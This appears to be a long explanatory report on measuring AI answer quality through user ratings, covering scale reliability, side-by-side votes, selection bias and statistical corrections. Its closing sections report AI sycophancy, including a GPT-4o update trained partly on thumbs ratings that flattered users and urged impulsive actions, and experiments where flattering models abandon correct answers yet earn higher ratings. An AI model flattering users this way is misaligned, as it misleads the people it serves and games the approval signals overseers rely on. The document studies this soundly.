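*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how people use a very fine scale to rate AI answers. The researchers paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants received up to four answers to their first message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so that people would not fix on particular numbers or try to match their earlier scores.

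Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because it shows how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. Scores of 90 and 20 express a much stronger preference than 60 and 55, but both pairs produce the same ranking, and an analyst can't recover the scores from it. Kirk and colleagues accept that the slider is more demanding, which adds noise, and that one person's scores are hard to compare with another's.

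Nearly identical answers can get very different scores. Kirk and colleagues found 124 groups in which both the prompts and the answers were almost identical. On average, the highest and lowest scores in a group were 36 points apart. In one case, two people asked which religion was best and received nearly the same polite refusal, which one scored 67 and the other 90.

If two people give the same refusal different scores, the person who scored it higher may have liked it more, or both may have found it equally acceptable and that person tends to push sliders further to the right. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. It is safer to compare one person's scores for different answers, because a habit of scoring high affects them all. Even then, Kirk and colleagues allowed for small differences by using a five-point threshold for ties when they ranked the models.

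### How many ratings does one answer need?

If people disagree this much, you can learn little about an answer from a single rating, whatever the format. A study of medical answers gives an idea of how many ratings might be enough. For *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (2026), Kremer, Knitza and colleagues collected 20 common patient questions about each of four diseases, including lupus. They put the questions to three chatbots and to Google Search, which showed an AI-written overview. Five patients with each disease rated the answers for empathy, clarity and trustworthiness on a five-point scale, without knowing which system had written them.

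Kremer and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

*V* is the variance between answers. *N* is the remaining variance, which arises because some raters are stricter than others and people disagree about particular answers. An ICC of 1 means that all raters agree on each answer's rating, and an ICC near zero means that the ratings hardly distinguish one answer from another.

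For single ratings by patients, the ICC was between 0.068 and 0.204, depending on the disease. For the average of five patients it was between 0.268 and 0.562. Averaging *k* ratings leaves *V* unchanged and divides *N* by *k*, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

ρₖ = *k*ρ₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of one rating and ρₖ that of the average of *k*. The formula reproduces the second pair of figures from the first:

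- 5 × 0.068 / (1 + 4 × 0.068) = 0.267, against a reported 0.268 (the difference is rounding)
- 5 × 0.204 / (1 + 4 × 0.204) = 0.562

Averaging also made the ratings more reliable for the five rheumatologists who rated the same answers. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.109 for a single rating and 0.379 for the average of all five. The doctors were no more consistent with one another than the patients were.

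Rearranging the formula gives the number of ratings needed to reach a chosen reliability:

*k* = ρₖ(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁(1 − ρₖ))

Researchers often aim for a reliability of about 0.8. Reaching that takes 16 ratings of the same answer if a single rating has a reliability of 0.2 (4 × 0.8 / 0.2), and about 55 if a single rating has a reliability of 0.068 (4 × 0.932 / 0.068).

Very few products could collect that many ratings for a single answer. Users of Google's assistant for programmers rated about 0.6% of its replies. At that rate, an answer would need about 2,700 viewers to receive 16 ratings and about 9,200 to receive 55. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person, so most answers can never receive more than one rating. Averages for single answers make sense only where many people see the same text, such as an AI summary at the top of a popular search.

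Comparing whole systems is much easier, because a company can average over many answers as well as many people. Kremer and colleagues also asked raters to rank the four systems on every question. Google's Gemini came first in 59% of patients' rankings and 63% of doctors' rankings, a clear result despite the low reliability of each rating.

The ICC also depends on which answers people rate. If all the answers are good, *V* is small and the ICC is low even when raters are careful. This probably happened in the patient study, where most average ratings were near the favourable end of the scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students rate a far more varied set of 150 items, some of them toxic or false. The ICC for the average of all 12 raters was 0.957 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.941 from 0 to 10 and 0.953 from 0 to 100. The Spearman-Brown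 formula puts the reliability of a single rating at about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on those scales. For the 25 items that were open-ended chatbot answers, it was about 0.43 on the 0–5 scale.

The range of the scale made little difference in that experiment, but the students could use fractions on all three scales, so the 0–5 scale did not limit them to six options. Sparling and Sen cite older survey research that did vary the number of options. A review of 108 publications found that reliability generally rises with the number of points. A later study tested scales with 2 to 101 points and found that people were most consistent with 5 to 10. That result agrees with Kluver and colleagues' finding that ten options carried no more information than six.

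### What a side-by-side choice removes

A side-by-side choice avoids differences in how people use a rating scale. Suppose a strict customer would give answer A three stars and answer B two, while a generous customer would give A five and B four. If the strict customer sees only A and the generous one sees only B, B wins by four stars to three, even though both customers think A is better. If each customer sees both answers, both choose A. Differences in strictness also even out when enough customers are randomly assigned to the answers, but a side-by-side choice avoids them even with a single vote.

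*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) made an early case for comparisons. It used 3,608 conversations between Amazon customers and an Alexa chatbot that won a competition in 2018. Afterwards each customer rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again, and 44% gave a five. An expert read 50 of the conversations rated five and gave 27 of them four or less.

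Experts then compared about 400 pairs of conversations and chose the one that would make them more likely to return. When the customers' ratings differed by one point, such as a four and a five, the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time, so the ratings predicted their choice barely better than chance. That share fell to 38% for a two-point gap, 22% for three points and 16% for four points, the gap between a one and a five.

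Liang and colleagues treat the experts as correct, which is debatable, because the customers knew best whether they wanted to return. The chatbot is also very old. But their paper reports an observation by Amazon's Alexa team that may still apply: users had a clear order of preference among conversations they had given the same score.

The same thing happens when a company uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Researchers then had it directly compare the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one answer was better by the study's reference standard. It nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that its scores were too coarse to record.

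### What a side-by-side choice cannot show

If 60% of users prefer A to B, both answers might be excellent or both might be useless. The mathematics of rankings makes this plain. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

θA and θB are the scores of the two models, and only the difference between them matters. A 60% win rate implies a difference of about 0.41, but the scores could be 1.41 and 1, or −5 and −5.41. As Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Chatbot Arena gets around this by fixing one model's score at 1,114. The other scores then show how models compare with that one, but not whether any of them is good enough to use.

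A side-by-side choice also takes more effort. In Sparling and Sen's study, users took about 15 seconds to read and rate a product review, and probably spent most of that time reading. Someone comparing two AI answers has twice as much to read, but a choice between two buttons still provides at most one bit of information.

### Why ties need their own buttons

Users often have no preference between two answers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and found that roughly 30–40% were draws.

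Chatbot Arena treats a draw as half a win for each model. Suppose A wins 45 of 100 comparisons, B wins 25 and 30 are draws. A's share is (45 + 15) / 100 = 60%. If the site ignored draws, A's share would be 45 / 70 = 64%. Counting draws therefore narrows the gap between the two models' scores, which makes sense only if a draw means that they are equally capable.

Tang and colleagues found little sign that a draw in a side-by-side comparison means the two models are equally good. Draws were about as common between models with similar scores as between models with different ones, though slightly rarer when the gap was very large. They depended more on the question, and were 37% more likely when it was very easy and 35% more likely when it was highly objective, perhaps because both models gave the same correct answer. Ignoring draws when updating the models' scores improved predictions of later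 votes, including draws, by about 0.5–3% on average, depending on the scoring method.

A single "tie" button also combines opposite judgements. The 30 draws in the example could all be cases where both answers were good, which would give the company little to worry about, or cases where both were bad, which would mean the assistant fails nearly a third of the time. The ranking would be the same either way. Separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" would recover some of the information about absolute quality that a comparison loses. A "can't tell" button would keep people who don't know the subject out of both totals.

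Leaving out the tie option would force people to invent a preference. LLM judges seem to do this even when they can choose a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged only 4.25% of single-question comparisons to be ties, and it had trouble recognising when both answers were poor. It also reversed the human verdict 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that checked answers for specific facts.

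### Careless votes

Some people vote without reading. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes are careless, a model can move by up to five places in Chatbot Arena's ranking. They took 55,000 real votes, replaced some with random ones and recalculated the positions of three models:

| Model | Original position | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
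|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

Careless voters who choose at random narrow the gap between two models but on average do not reverse it. Chance has a larger effect when a model has few votes, as these three did. According to Zhao and colleagues, the three together appeared in less than 10% of the data, so a typical one might have had 1,800 votes. Replacing 180 votes at random would typically change its number of wins by about √(180 × ½) ≈ 9, or half a percentage point of its win rate. That can move a model several places when dozens have similar scores. The changes in the second row of the table look like chance, since the model fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%.

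Careless votes are hard to remove, because a random vote looks the same as an honest but unusual opinion. Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many real votes are careless, but they suggest checking whether a person's votes together produce a sensible ranking of the models, or asking people to explain their choices.

A ranking can be fragile even if every vote is sincere. Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes in Chatbot Arena and found that removing 0.003% of all votes could change which model came first. Ordinary carelessness would rarely affect exactly those votes, but the result means the top two models were nearly tied. Rankings from MT-bench, a test with carefully written questions and expert raters, were notably more stable.

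## Who leaves a rating, and how much does the silence of the rest distort the result?

Whichever format a company chooses, it gets ratings only from users who decide to leave them. These users are rarely a random sample, so selection bias is likely, whereas a low response rate from a random sample would only make the results less precise.

### How many people rate?

Users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to about 0.1% of messages, and the programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* rated 0.6% of turns. By contrast, users rated 42.5% of answers about rheumatic diseases in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026). Those users knew they were taking part in research, while most people using a commercial product just want to finish their task.

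Users seem to leave more ratings when asked. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,000 conversations with an Alexa assistant for cooking and DIY. The assistant asked for a rating from one to five at the end of a conversation, and users rated 16.7% of conversations. Conversations averaged 6.8 turns, so the assistant received about one rating for every 41 turns, or 2.5%, which is about four times the rate for Google's programmers. The 16.7% figure is about 28 times Google's rate, but those two rates use different units.

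The highest feedback rates come from studies in which rating is part of the participants' task. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked 11 participants for feedback after each completed analysis and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations. This ratio of 86.5% isn't a true response rate, because one analysis could take several conversations. If the 111 conversations covered only 96 analyses, the participants would have given feedback every time.

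What happens during a conversation can also affect whether people rate it. *Experience developing a pediatric medical chatbot in Singapore* describes a chatbot that asked for feedback at the end of each session. In 2022, users rated 7.5% of the sessions that the chatbot handled alone and 21% of those that moved to a live chat with staff. The live chats were nearly three times as likely to be rated, and they also scored higher, with an average of 4.26 out of five compared with 3.37.

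### Doctors who mostly explained their complaints

For a month, 28 senior doctors at a university hospital in Brussels tried an AI assistant built into the hospital's patient records. It could summarise a patient's history, find test results and draft notes. The doctors could give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then choose a reason and write a comment. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that the doctors rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), giving 25 a thumbs-up and 22 a thumbs-down.

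The doctors added comments to 13 of the 22 thumbs-downs (59%) but to only 5 of the 25 thumbs-ups (20%). Thumbs-downs therefore made up 47% of the ratings but received 72% of the comments. Some of the comments on thumbs-ups were also complaints, including one that the assistant had not accurately transcribed a surgical protocol. Reading only the comments would give a much worse impression of the assistant than counting the ratings, and neither method would show what the doctors thought of the 768 answers they didn't rate.

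Griot and colleagues suggest that busy doctors saw little reason to make extra clicks to rate an answer that was merely good enough. They did not test this, but if they are right, many of the unrated answers were satisfactory and the 53% share of thumbs-ups understates how often doctors were satisfied. Some unrated answers may also have contained mistakes that doctors didn't notice or had no time to report.

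Some tasks went unrated. Doctors began 73 of their 482 conversations to draft notes. At the average rate, these would have produced about seven ratings, but the doctors left none. The hospital could not have learned from the ratings whether the drafts were any good.

When the hospital opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students, it collected 190 ratings in five months, covering less than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues think the volunteers in the pilot were unusually engaged and may have rated more because they knew researchers were observing them. A pilot may therefore lead a company to expect far too many ratings after launch. The share of thumbs-ups fell from 53% in the pilot to 47% after the assistant was opened to everyone. This doesn't show that the answers got worse, because different people were rating and the pilot collected only 47 ratings, so the difference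 could easily be due to chance.

### Who used ChatGPT's buttons?

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after the product's launch. At some point, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had said whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the original, and 29% had written a comment.

These shares are probably much higher than those among ChatGPT users in general. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through forums for AI developers and enthusiasts and partly through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They chose the Prolific respondents after a screening survey that asked about submitting feedback. The figures also count anyone who had ever used a button, so they are a poor guide to how many answers people rated.

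The survey is more useful for comparing groups of users. People who used ChatGPT daily were more likely to have used the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak (Cramér's V of 0.17 and 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Even if frequent users are only slightly more likely to rate an answer, the effect matters because they also see more answers. Suppose that 100 daily users see 300 answers each in a month and rate 1% of them, while 900 occasional users see 10 each and rate 0.5%. The company receives 300 ratings from the daily users and 45 from the occasional ones, so a tenth of its users supply 87% of its ratings. If occasional users find the product confusing, the overall ratings will barely show it.

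Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked people who had never left feedback why not, and 78 replied:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, so saw no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to give feedback | 7 |
| Other | 5 |
| Dissatisfied, but did not expect feedback to help | 1 |

The 34 people who didn't know about the option or how to use it would have stayed silent whatever they thought of an answer. They might leave ratings if the buttons were more visible. Among the others, 17 were silent because they were satisfied and only one was silent despite being dissatisfied, which suggests that ratings make ChatGPT look worse than its users thought it was. But people who disliked ChatGPT enough to stop using it were unlikely to be in the survey.

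### Volunteered and requested ratings

People also choose which answers to rate. *Who's in Charge?* warns that Claude's thumbs data may over-represent conversations that were notably helpful or notably bad. The Alexa ratings, which cluster at one and five stars, fit this pattern. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people mostly rate after a strong experience, but the same cluster would appear if everyone had left a rating and most people had either loved or hated the assistant.

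Online reviews raise a similar problem. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) plotted the average rating given by each of 1.4 million users of Yelp, where people review restaurants and other businesses. Among users with fewer than five ratings, the averages peaked at five stars, with a second peak at one, while those of more frequent raters peaked at four. This may mean that people who seldom write reviews do so only when they are delighted or furious. But some of the contrast would appear even if both groups rated in the same way, because a single rating can easily produce an average of one or five, which fifty ratings almost never do.

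To measure how people's choice of what to rate affects the results, researchers need to compare ratings people volunteered with ratings of items picked at random. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) did this in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, using LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service. Listeners could rate any song from one to five as it played. In 2006, the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with the ones the same people had already volunteered for songs in that set. The main comparison covered 5,400 listeners.

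Ratings of four and five were many times rarer for the random songs than for songs people chose to rate. The difference came mainly from which songs people rated. Listeners were probably not harsher during the study, since in about 1,700 cases a listener rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings generally agreed.

Listeners' own accounts support this. About 65% told Marlin and colleagues that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, 78% said so for songs they hated, and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

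But LaunchCast also used ratings to decide what to play, so listeners heard fewer songs they disliked. Similarly, if people stop asking an AI assistant about subjects it has answered badly, its average rating may rise even though its answers on those subjects are as bad as before.

Ratings can therefore be biased in either direction. LaunchCast's listeners were most eager to rate music they loved, perhaps because their ratings changed what they heard next, while the doctors in Brussels put most of their effort into complaints. A company can't use a correction from another product without knowing that its own users behave the same way.

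### What can 60 ratings show about 10,000 answers?

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, each to a different user, and receives 45 thumbs-ups and 15 thumbs-downs. Assume that everyone who presses thumbs-up is satisfied and everyone who presses thumbs-down is not. Without further assumptions, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.45% (45 users), if all the silent users were dissatisfied, to 99.85% (9,985 users), if all of them were satisfied.

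The gap between the bounds always equals the share of users who did not rate, which is 99.4% here. Even a response rate of 42.5% would leave a gap of 57.5 percentage points.

To narrow the range, the company has to assume something about who rates. Let *q* be the share of users who are satisfied and *p* the chance that a satisfied user rates. Let *r* be the chance that a dissatisfied user rates divided by the chance that a satisfied one does, so a dissatisfied user rates with probability *rp*. With *N* answers, the expected numbers of thumbs-ups (*U*) and thumbs-downs (*D*) are:

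*U* = *Nqp*

*D* = *N*(1 − *q*)*rp*

Dividing *D* by *r* gives *N*(1 − *q*)*p*, the number of thumbs-downs the company would have received if dissatisfied users were exactly as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Adding *U* to this gives *Np*, and *U* divided by *Np* is *q*. Therefore:

*q* = *U* / (*U* + *D*/*r*)

If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, *r* is 1 and the share of satisfied users is 45/60 = 75%. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, the share is 45/(45 + 5) = 90%. If they are a third as likely, the share is 45/(45 + 45) = 50%. The table shows how all three situations produce the same 60 clicks.

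| *r* | Satisfied users | Share of them who rate | Dissatisfied users | Share of them who rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5,000 | 0.9% | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 7,500 | 0.6% | 2,500 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 9,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1.5% |

More ratings would make each estimate more precise but, as with an ambiguous button, would not show which row is right. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that the company has two equations and three unknowns: the share of satisfied users, the response rate of satisfied users, and the response rate of dissatisfied users.

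The most extreme possibilities are unlikely, though. Satisfaction could be 99.85% only if every dissatisfied user rated, which would make *r* about 222, and 0.45% only if every satisfied user rated, which would make *r* about 0.0015. A company that can justify a narrower range for *r*, such as 1 to 3, can report a much narrower range for satisfaction, in this case 75% to 90%.

### When the bias cancels

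Comparing two versions of an assistant is easier than measuring either one. Dividing the equation for *U* by the equation for *D* gives the odds of a thumbs-up:

*U*/*D* = (1/*r*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

The response rate *p* has disappeared. If *r* is the same for versions A and B, it disappears too when the company divides one version's odds by the other's:

(*U*_B/*D*_B) / (*U*_A/*D*_A) = [*q*_B/(1 − *q*_B)] / [*q*_A/(1 − *q*_A)]

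Suppose version A receives the 45 thumbs-ups and 15 thumbs-downs from before, and version B receives 60 and 10. The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs is 3 for A and 6 for B, so B has doubled the odds that a user is satisfied, whatever the value of *r*. The company still can't tell how many more users are satisfied, because satisfaction rises from 50% to 67% if *r* is 1/3, but only from 90% to 95% if *r* is 3.

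The ratio of 2 could also be due to chance. Its natural logarithm is 0.69, with a standard error of √(1/45 + 1/15 + 1/60 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45. That is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so these ratings are too few to show that B is better. Ten times as many ratings, in the same proportions, would be enough.

The comparison fails if the new version changes *r*. Suppose B ends each answer with "Tell me if anything is wrong", and half of the dissatisfied users who would have pressed thumbs-down now reply in the chat instead. B's odds double even if its answers are no better than A's. Requiring users to choose a reason after a thumbs-down could have the same effect.

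Random assignment makes the two versions' users comparable, but *r* can still differ because the versions may fail in different ways. If A's failures are mostly dull answers and B's are mostly harmful ones, B's dissatisfied users may skip the thumbs and look for a way to report the problem, as some participants did in the eBay interviews. B would then look better than it is. Comparisons between different products, or between a pilot and a full launch, are riskier because both the users and the way the product asks for ratings may differ.

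### Asking a random sample

The most direct remedy is to ask randomly chosen people for ratings. The chatbot in *Evaluating the Usability of an HIV Prevention Artificial Intelligence Chatbot in Malaysia* asked users at random moments whether its information was useful. Users gave ratings in 127 of 393 interactions, and 11% of the people who gave ratings chose a thumbs-down.

Selecting users at random avoids relying on people who volunteer because they feel strongly, but it doesn't make those selected reply. Suppose a company asks 500 randomly chosen users whether they were satisfied, and 200 reply, 180 of them saying yes. That is 90% of those who replied, but if nothing is known about the other 300, the share of all 500 who were satisfied could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. The company therefore needs to record every request, including those that users ignore. It should also avoid asking only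 at the natural end of a conversation, because people who give up halfway would never see the question.

The company must decide whether to sample answers or users. In the earlier example, where 100 daily users saw 30,000 of the 39,000 answers, a random sample of answers would mostly reach those 100 people. That works for estimating the share of answers that satisfy the person who received them. To estimate the share of satisfied users, the company should choose users at random and then pick one answer that each of them received.

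### Following up people who did not rate

A company can learn about the 300 silent users by contacting a random subset of them again, perhaps with a shorter question or a small payment. Suppose it contacts 60, of whom 45 reply and 36 of those (80%) are satisfied. People who replied the first time made up 40% of the sample and those who did not made up 60%, so the combined estimate is:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 80% = 84%

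This assumes that the 15 people who ignored both requests are like the 45 who answered the second. If all 15 were dissatisfied, the estimate would be 72%, and if all were satisfied, it would be 87%. The follow-up reduced the uncertainty due to missing ratings from 60 percentage points to 15, but with only 45 replies, the estimate also has considerable random error.

Asking for a rating later can change what people are rating. Someone who liked an answer on Monday may discover on Wednesday that the instructions don't work. The delay helps if the company wants to know whether its answers solve problems, but it can't then assume that immediate and delayed ratings measure the same thing. The company should show people the original answer again, since they may not remember which one they are being asked about.

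### Weighting the ratings it already has

An easier method, called inverse-probability weighting, is to give more weight to ratings from groups that seldom rate. If a group rates 5% of its sessions, each rating stands for 20 sessions and gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20.

In the Singapore chatbot's 2022 data, live chats made up 4% of sessions but 10% of ratings, and they scored higher than chatbot-only sessions. The plain average of all ratings is 3.46. Weighting each rating by the number of sessions it represents, about 13 for a chatbot-only session and about 5 for a live chat, lowers the average to 3.41. The correction is small because live chats were rare.

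Weighting assumes that, within each group, people who rate are like people who don't. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", which means that once the analyst accounts for what the company recorded, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what the rating would have been. If unhappy parents were more likely to rate the Singapore chatbot than happy ones, the weighted average would still be too low. The method also needs some ratings from every group, so it could not have shown the Brussels hospital what its doctors thought of the drafted notes.

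Morandi and Viswanathan tested weighting in simulations. They took 10,232 AI answers that GPT-4 had scored out of ten and counted those with at least seven points, 62.5% of the total, as satisfactory. They then simulated users who rated only some of the answers, and tried to recover the 62.5% from those ratings. In one simulation, the chance of a rating depended only on the topic. In another, dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

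| Method | Only topic affects who rates | Dissatisfaction also affects who rates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.5 | 36.3 |
| Weighting by topic | 0.2 | 24.6 |
| Assumed values for response rates and *r* | 12.5 | 7.7 |

Weighting by topic removed almost all of the error when topic was the only source of bias, but only about a third when dissatisfaction also affected who left a rating.

The last row is a statistical model that starts by assuming that satisfied users rate roughly 7% of answers and dissatisfied users are roughly 2.5 times as likely to rate. It did much better than the other methods when there was such a bias and worse when there was none. The simulation's design also helped the model, because satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers depending on the topic, and the midpoint of that range is exactly the 7% it assumes.

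A real company would have to find its own values. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating *r* from the dashboard by assuming, for this step only, that about half of users are satisfied, which makes *r* equal to *D*/*U*. Putting that into the formula for *q* gives *U*/(*U* + *U*), or 50%, whatever the counts are, so the model starts from the assumption that half of users are satisfied. They argue that this isn't circular because the model allows *r* to vary widely around the estimate, but the ratings contain little information that could correct the assumption.

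A random sample provides a better estimate of *r*. If the company with 45 thumbs-ups and 15 thumbs-downs had found through its follow-up that 84% of users were satisfied, it could rearrange the formula:

*r* = (*D*/*U*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) = (1/3) × (0.84/0.16) = 1.75

It could then apply this value to the ordinary thumbs ratings for the next few months, until it changes the widget or its assistant starts making different kinds of mistakes. The value is rough because the sample is so small. A true share of 77% would imply an *r* of 1.1, and a share of 91% would imply an *r* of 3.4.

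## Does a high rating mean a good answer?

Even if every user rated every answer sincerely and understood the question, the ratings would show only how many users were satisfied. People can be satisfied with a wrong answer or annoyed by a helpful one. To check whether ratings measure correctness or usefulness, researchers have to compare them with separate evidence of that quality. AI companies and university researchers have made several such comparisons, and in some of them people gave higher ratings to answers that served them worse.

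### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI said the updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI used user ratings both in training the update and in deciding to release it. The training combined several reward signals, each of which scored the model's answers, and OpenAI added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

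An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If thumbs count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the frank answer scores higher, 9 to 7.8. If they count for three-fifths as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 11.4 to 11, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

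The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of a user, so the thumbs signal was not the only possible cause of the flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI doesn't report results for the same update without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from user ratings.

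Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch check specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response. It completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

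The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model flatter them more, and the same tendency also raises its score in the test. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

### How people rate flattery in experiments

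Experiments can isolate the effect of sycophancy better than a product update that changed several things at once. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be wrong, then saw an AI answer that sided with either the narrator or Reddit. In the other, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

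In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the invented disputes and 10% in the real ones, and more convinced that they (or the narrator) were right. If a good answer is one that helps someone see a dispute fairly, participants in the first experiment gave the wrong answers higher ratings. The second experiment is harder to interpret because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

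Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same model that differed only in their instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. The researchers tested each version on ordinary knowledge questions and on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each talked to one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The last two columns of the table show how much higher these people rated each version than the objective one, on five-point scales.

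| Version | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct under pressure | Satisfaction | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

The strongly sycophantic version abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure, yet people were about half a point more satisfied with it than with the objective version. People never saw the test questions, and the policy questions had no correct answer, so they were not knowingly choosing falsehoods. The instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have rated the objective version lower because of how it disagreed.

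The objective version wasn't clearly more useful in practice, either. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write emails, get feedback from one of the versions and revise their drafts. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used.

People also seem to reward flattery only up to a point. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, collected about 1,000 valid questionnaires on answers that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence at first rose with the amount of validation, then fell. Ratings are therefore more likely to reveal lavish praise than polite acceptance of a user's mistaken assumption.

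Users who recognise sycophancy may still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which warnings changed how people saw sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them. If a company taught its users to spot flattery, they might give flattering answers lower ratings but be swayed by them as much as before.

### High ratings for conversations that users may regret

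The Claude study *Who's in Charge?* looked for a similar problem in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude agreed with users who believed they were the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote the exact messages for users to send to a romantic partner.

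In the study, flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations in general, for all three kinds of risk. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, the share depended on the kind of harm. It was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had sent a message or taken some other action that did not reflect their values. In the latter conversations, users often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Ratings apparently depended more on whether users had realised that the conversation had harmed them than on whether it had.

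Apart from the self-selected raters and the whole-conversation ratings, the study's main limit is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Conversations about relationships might also attract more thumbs-ups than conversations about broken code, whatever Claude says. Topic probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the researchers found a consistent pattern across subject areas. Most flagged conversations also showed only a potential for harm, and some of those users may have received the help they needed.

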